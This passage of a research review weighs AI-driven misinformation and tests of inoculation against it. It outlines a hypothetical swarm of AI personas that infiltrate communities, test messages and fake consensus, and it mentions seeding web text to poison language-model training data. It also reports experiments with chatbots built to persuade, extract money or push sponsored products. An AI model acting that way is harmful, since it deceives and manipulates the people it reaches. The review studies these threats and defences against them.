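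Platforms usually catch bot networks because the accounts behave too much alike. AI agents that use different slang, photographs and posting times would be harder to detect this way. In the scenario that Schroeder and colleagues describe, the operator maps a social network, places AI personas in its communities and has them try out many versions of a message. Other personas then adopt the versions that get a response. The personas like each other's posts, and because they don't get tired, they can stay for months and become familiar members of a group. Eventually real people see what looks like a crowd of strangers from both political sides who have all come to the same view.

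That impression is powerful because agreement among independent people is evidence. Suppose 100 people guess a number and each is typically wrong by 10. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out and the average is wrong by about 1. If all 100 copied the same source, the average is still wrong by 10. A swarm's agreement is of this second kind, because its accounts look independent but share a single source.

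Schroeder and colleagues also warn that thousands of personas could hound a journalist or politician out of public life. Exposing a swarm might even help the attackers, because people who know that swarms exist may dismiss real opponents as bots. Operators could also fill the web with text meant to end up in the training data of language models, so that later models repeat it. The article cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network as a sign that this is already happening, since its hundreds of near-identical sites attract few human readers.

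The authors call the harms "conditional claims", and they report no experiment with a swarm and no count of swarms in operation. They cite a study by Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand as evidence that language models can shift deep-seated beliefs, but in that study the model talked people out of conspiracy theories, and the facts supported its case. A swarm would have to talk people into false beliefs, and those people would not have agreed to take part in an experiment.

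The historical example that Schroeder and colleagues use does not fit their argument well. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large Twitter operation with posts written by people. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign of how slow and costly human operators are, which AI would fix. But the operation already had plenty of posts. It failed to reach people outside a small group, and more posts would not obviously have helped. The case for AI swarms depends on them being better at getting into communities, which nobody has shown.

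The proposed remedies mostly concern platforms and markets:

- Platforms would have to scan constantly for suspicious coordination, with outside audits. Because the detectors look at who is acting together and not at what they say, nobody has to rule on what is true.
- Optional "AI shields" would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them.
- Stronger proof that a person is behind an account would raise the cost of fakes. The authors want people to be able to verify themselves and still post anonymously, since dissidents need that.
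- Platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread, and discount fake engagement when they rank posts.
- An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities and other organisations, would collect evidence and publish verified reports.
- Clearly labelled defensive agents could answer a campaign or warn people before it arrives. The authors consider this perhaps the most dangerous of their ideas, because a government could use the same agents against its critics.

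Many of these proposals depend on telling swarms from real grassroots movements. The authors admit this is difficult, because real movements also appear suddenly and their members say similar things, and attackers can train swarms to imitate them. The authors give prebunking a small role, as a way to help people "spot the fingerprints of AI swarms". That fits poorly with their argument in the rest of the article that swarms are dangerous because they leave so few fingerprints.

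### Supply or demand?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI misinformation are overblown. The internet already holds far more falsehoods than anyone could read. Most people see few of them because they get their news from other sources, and the minority who look for them find them easily. If demand and reach limit the spread of misinformation, producing more of it changes little. Better quality also changes little, because crude fakes already satisfy people who want to believe them and honest publishers can use the same tools. Simon added, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, that the three did not want to "dismiss all concerns around the technology".

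The prediction that AI will make misinformation much worse depends heavily on van der Linden's comparison of misinformation to a virus. If the comparison holds, a machine that produces more falsehoods will mislead more people. Critics of *Foolproof* reject the comparison. The philosopher Dan Williams, reviewing the book for Boston Review in 2023, argued that people are choosy about what they believe and that misinformation is often more a symptom of distrust and division than their cause.

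The sceptics have the better evidence on personalisation. The worry dates from the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles and boasted that it could target American voters by personality. Van der Linden took the threat seriously in a 2018 *Scientific American* article, "Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion". Sandra Matz and colleagues had provided some support for this view in 2017, when they reported that Facebook advertisements matched to people's personalities got up to 40% more clicks than mismatched ones. But Facebook's software helped decide who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed from the start, as in the Instagram study of inoculation.

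A 2025 meta-analysis found almost no effect of personality targeting, so Cambridge Analytica is unlikely to have swung an election this way. Language models make it easy to tailor messages, but tailoring doesn't necessarily make them more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for an experiment with more than 8,000 people, published in 2024. Messages tailored to the reader's characteristics were no more persuasive overall than general ones. These results don't rule out that a swarm could persuade people in a different way, by learning a community's slang to pass as a member.

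Van der Linden has replied to the sceptics several times, though mostly about misinformation in general rather than AI-generated misinformation. In February 2024, van der Linden, McIntyre and Lewandowsky (2024) responded to the charge of "moral panic" and wrote that "disinformation season is upon us". That June, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* comment that van der Linden co-wrote, called the fight against misinformation "valid, warranted and urgently required". A paper by Ceren Budak and colleagues in the same issue found that exposure to misinformation was low and concentrated, as Scientific American's *Combating misinformation runs deeper than swatting away fake news* points out. Van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2024) returned to the subject in October in *Misinformation is a threat to society*.

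*Why misinformation must not be ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2025) responds most directly, disputing both that misinformation is rare and that it has no causal influence on what people do. Its case for causal influence is the stronger of the two. In a 2021 experiment by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, false claims about COVID-19 vaccines cut the share of people who would definitely accept one by about six percentage points. Even an uncommon false belief can do damage, since a few people can burn down a phone mast.

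Estimates of how common misinformation is depend on how it is defined. Studies that find little of it tend to count visits to known unreliable sites, so they would miss the accurate but misleading *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination. Van der Linden is right that such stories matter. But a newspaper wrote that one without AI, so a broader definition probably makes AI's share of the problem smaller.

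### What has happened since

Evidence from the 2024 elections better supports the sceptics. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted effects of generative AI had not arrived and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. Before the American vote, the Atlantic Council (2024) had similarly observed that people treated most deepfakes "more like memes than credible evidence". However, the AI tools available then were much less capable than today's.

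By 2026 there was far more AI-generated material in circulation. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, examines 112 items from January 2025 to March 2026 that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times. The researchers judged 94 of them substantially misleading and 46 capable of contributing to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential. These figures are evidence that some AI misinformation could do harm. They can't establish how much of it Britons see or how it affects them, because the items were a selection and the harms were mostly potential.

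Covert operations have also started to use AI. The Atlantic Council reports that the Russian operation Doppelganger promoted some of its websites with social media advertisements made by generative AI. The University of Cambridge, writing about the market in fake accounts, mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations, which is closer to a swarm.

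The existence of such a network doesn't show that it persuaded anyone. But these are the operations investigators caught, and a swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe would be harder to find.

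## Can inoculation protect people from manipulation by AI?

How well inoculation works depends on what the AI is doing. A language model can write a prebunk that protects people against a particular false story for at least a week. Warning people that AI-written text may mislead them lowers their trust in AI, but does less to stop a misleading article from influencing them. A short warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot has roughly halved the chatbot's effect, though researchers measured this only straight afterwards. No experiment so far has exposed people to an AI swarm.

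### Prebunks written by AI

Issue-based inoculation is slow because somebody has to write a new message for every falsehood. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tried to use a language model for most of that work. Van der Linden was one of the paper's four authors, and *Royal Society Open Science* published the final version in August 2026.

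They started with the rumour that widespread fraud had changed election results. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, an article promoting the rumour, a page of official facts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and a prompt asking for an inoculating article. They edited the prompt and tried again until the resulting article needed no more changes. Then they used the finished prompt for four more rumours, about voter rolls, hacking, faulty voting machines and suspicious shifts in the count after election day. In Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, Linegar recalls that it took "a lot of iteration" before the model weakened the claims without repeating them word for word.

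In August 2024, 4,293 registered American voters rated their confidence in one of the rumours from 0 to 10. About half next read the AI-written prebunk, and the rest read an AI-written article about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read a real article from the right-wing news site Breitbart that promoted the rumour, lightly edited for length, and rated their confidence again.

| Average rating (0–10) | Before | After | Change |
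|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour, no prebunk | 4.89 | 5.32 | +0.43 |
| Belief in the rumour, prebunk | 4.85 | 4.78 | −0.07 |
| Belief in the voter-roll rumour, no prebunk | 4.78 | 5.79 | +1.01 |
| Belief in the voter-roll rumour, prebunk | 4.68 | 4.73 | +0.05 |
| Confidence in the national count, no prebunk | 6.62 | 6.25 | −0.37 |
| Confidence in the national count, prebunk | 6.69 | 6.52 | −0.17 |

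The overall effect on belief was small, at half a point (*d* = −0.23). On average, the prebunk kept belief in the rumour from rising but did not lower it. It worked best against the voter-roll article, the most persuasive of the five. The article about late shifts in the count persuaded nobody, so there was nothing to prevent. Linegar and colleagues found no sign that the prebunks backfired with Republicans.

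A week later, the effect on belief was smaller but still detectable, while the effect on confidence in the election was not detectable. The preprint describes the prebunks as increasing that confidence, but confidence fell in both groups. The published abstract, reproduced in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, says more accurately that the prebunks "modestly offset declines".

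They also report that articles written with human feedback worked no better than those the AI wrote alone. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to produce prebunks quickly, but the comparison is weak. The researchers had refined the prompt on the fraud rumour, so the human-reviewed article dealt with fraud and the others with different rumours. Any benefit from the review therefore can't be separated from differences between the topics. They also hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and no group read a prebunk written entirely by a person.

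The model also had the unusual advantage of access to the article that participants were about to read. In practice, somebody would first have to notice a rumour and find people who had not yet heard it. The method also needs a trusted source of facts, and the CISA page that supplied them is no longer online.

### Articles or chatbots?

If McGuire guessed correctly that active inoculation works better, a conversation might work better than an article. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested both on 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, followed a script in which it introduced a rumour, refuted it, asked for the person's reaction and answered questions before moving on. The article group read much the same material.

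Across both formats, people who received a prebunk scored 0.32 points lower on belief in the rumour than those who read or chatted about something else. When the researchers asked again after the election, the gap was 0.20 points. The article worked about as well as the chatbot, but the article groups had only 624 people, so the experiment could have missed any difference that wasn't large.

More surprisingly, the prebunks also lowered belief in rumours on a topic they had not covered, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance. But the two topics were closely related. One concerned non-citizens voting and the other concerned dead or impossibly old people on the voter rolls, so reassurance about one could easily carry over to the other. The effect may have been larger for the uncovered rumours because participants had not read articles promoting them immediately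 beforehand.

It isn't clear how much inoculation theory is needed to explain these results. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments in the United States and Brazil with messages written without AI. One experiment compared prebunks with and without a forewarning about conspiracy theories. According to Scientific American, the version without the warning worked best. If that also holds for the AI-written prebunks, people may be responding mainly to facts about how elections work.

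### Warnings about AI-written text

People wrote the false stories in the Linegar experiments, whereas Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write the misleading text for *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Van der Linden was not on the team, but Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker, his co-authors on other work, were.

In the first experiment, most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The article influenced people about equally whether the byline named "Alex Kennedy" or ChatGPT. Some of those who saw ChatGPT's name had first read a short warning that AI systems reproduce human biases and make things up. They trusted AI less in general, but the article influenced them as much as it influenced people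 who had read no warning. ChatGPT's usual disclaimer that it can make mistakes changed neither people's trust in AI nor their views.

In the second experiment, with 620 people, ChatGPT added invented experts and statistics to the misleading article, and the warning described that trick. The warning may have slightly reduced the article's influence (*d* = 0.25), but the result could be due to chance. A debunking message after the article did reduce its influence (*d* = 0.36), although Spearing and colleagues could not show that it worked better than the warning. Only people who received both the warning and the debunking message held views that the researchers couldn't distinguish from those of people who had never read the article.

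This tested one rather weak kind of inoculation, a passage that criticized the source of the text but gave people no arguments about economics. A warning about AI can also help only people who know that AI wrote what they are reading, and propagandists have no reason to tell them. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spotted AI-written misinformation about the war in Ukraine only 59% of the time.

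A later preprint, *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, reports better results from a study of 400 people that used an AI-written article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. A written warning reduced general trust in AI and the article's effect on beliefs. Adding an educational activity reduced them further, but neither version removed the article's influence entirely. This fits McGuire's guess about active inoculation, though the active group also received more teaching because it did the activity in addition to the reading.

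Lower trust in AI has drawbacks as well as benefits, because much of what AI writes is accurate. In both studies, everyone who received a warning then read a misleading article. The researchers measured general trust, but this design meant they did not test whether warned people would also reject accurate AI text, as Spearing and colleagues acknowledge. A warning that made people distrust anything with ChatGPT's name on it could have produced the same results.

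Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. Their briefing resembled technique-based inoculation. Participants learned 13 groups of persuasion strategies, how common each is in misinformation and which tend to occur together, and practised spotting them. They were also reminded that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. In the experiment, 749 American adults used a seven-point scale to rate a mix of true claims and false ones written by GPT-4o.

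People who received the briefing rated true and false claims slightly further apart than people who did not (by 0.23 points), but this difference could be due to chance. It was 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and almost zero on familiar ones. Belief in the true claims stayed the same, so the briefing did not make people more suspicious of everything. But the true claims came from news outlets and official sources, so accurate AI text was again untested, and someone could have done well by recognising GPT-4o's style without judging whether anything was true.

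Guo and colleagues had first tried the briefing on GPT-4o-mini, which answered as if it were a series of real survey respondents. The gap grew by 1.29 points among these simulated respondents, more than five times as much as it did among people. Developers who test such defences only on simulated people could badly overestimate how well the defences work.

### Using AI to find manipulation

The strategies in the briefing came from a language model too. GPT-4o labelled the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and two researchers condensed some 28,000 labels into 48 strategies. In all 15 languages with enough claims to check, conspiracy theories appeared with appeals to fear and with fabrication more often than expected by chance. This approach depends on GPT models reading many languages well. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) tested that ability in *GPT is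 an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, using about 48,000 tweets, headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages. Two of the researchers, Steve Rathje and Jay Van Bavel, had worked with van der Linden on the study of partisan posts. The team asked three GPT models plain questions, such as how negative a headline is from 1 to 7, and compared the answers with human ratings. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, the best GPT result for each task averaged 0.67, compared with 0.74 for systems that other researchers had trained for those tasks. GPT scored lowest on Tsonga, a southern African language, at 0.45. Newer models would probably do better.

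A tool like this could help catch rumours early by searching posts in many languages for fear, anger or insults and passing the suspicious ones to a person, who could decide whether to prepare a prebunk. But Rathje and colleagues tested sentiment, emotion, offensiveness and moral language, none of which is the same as manipulation. The map of strategies has a similar gap. More than three quarters of the fact-checked claims were false or misleading, so the map shows how falsehoods persuade but not whether true claims persuade differently.

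*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) applies McGuire's scheme to the language model that detects disinformation. Before the model judges a text, the researchers warn it that the text may hide malicious intent and give it an analysis of what that intent might be.

### When the AI argues back

A chatbot can respond to objections, so a refutation read in advance may not cover the argument a person ends up facing. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a warning with no refutation. Rand is one of the main proponents of accuracy prompts.

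Their two experiments had 3,208 American participants, who gave their opinion on a political issue, talked with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then gave their opinion again. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or background checks for gun buyers. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can be "'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present only one side.

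The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). On a 100-point scale, it prevented a shift of 1.8 points in the housing experiment and just over 3 points in the other. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. People's general trust in AI barely changed, unlike in the studies of AI-written articles.

This resembles the forewarning half of McGuire's method. Orchinik and Rand took the idea from persuasion knowledge theory, according to which people resist persuasion once they recognise the attempt. Their participants saw no weakened example of the chatbot's arguments and learned no counterarguments. The result is somewhat at odds with that of Carey and colleagues, whose prebunks worked better without a warning. Perhaps a warning matters more when people expect a neutral assistant than when they already know that a subject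 is contested.

People who have just read that an AI may manipulate them might also be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. The housing experiment partly guards against this, because participants also chose which of two organisations should receive a donation. A harder problem is that these issues have reasonable arguments on both sides, so resisting the chatbot doesn't necessarily show better judgement. If the same warning halved the effect of the chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories, it would do harm. Orchinik and Rand say future research should test this kind of beneficial persuasion.

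Warnings have been less effective in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers warned some participants that a chatbot would promote certain products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% chose a sponsored product, compared with about 61% of those who got neither the warning nor the labels. This difference could be due to chance.

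A longer lesson might prepare people better. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) uses McGuire's theory to argue that people need to experience AI's failures, not just read about them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in a 15-minute tutorial. The player acts as a language model in training, predicting the next word, then imitating sample answers, then picking the answers that earn a reward. Along the way, the player writes persuasive messages and sees how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade.

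Afterwards, 274 people each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money out of them by any means, and one recommended hotels while favouring certain ones. The odds that a chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had played the game than among those who had watched a video on the history of AI. If the chatbots had persuaded half of the video group, that would mean they persuaded about 37% of the players. The evidence is weak, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4% reduction to a 65% reduction.

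Like *Bad News*, the tutorial puts players on the persuader's side, but it teaches them about the machine rather than about tricks in what they read. Fan and colleagues concede that it seems to have built resistance to good and bad requests alike. They see a hint of better judgement in the amounts people agreed to pay. Among those who gave in, players offered more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the money-seeking chatbot ($43 against $61). However, no real money changed hands, and the averages for the money-seeking chatbot probably come from little more than a dozen people in each group.
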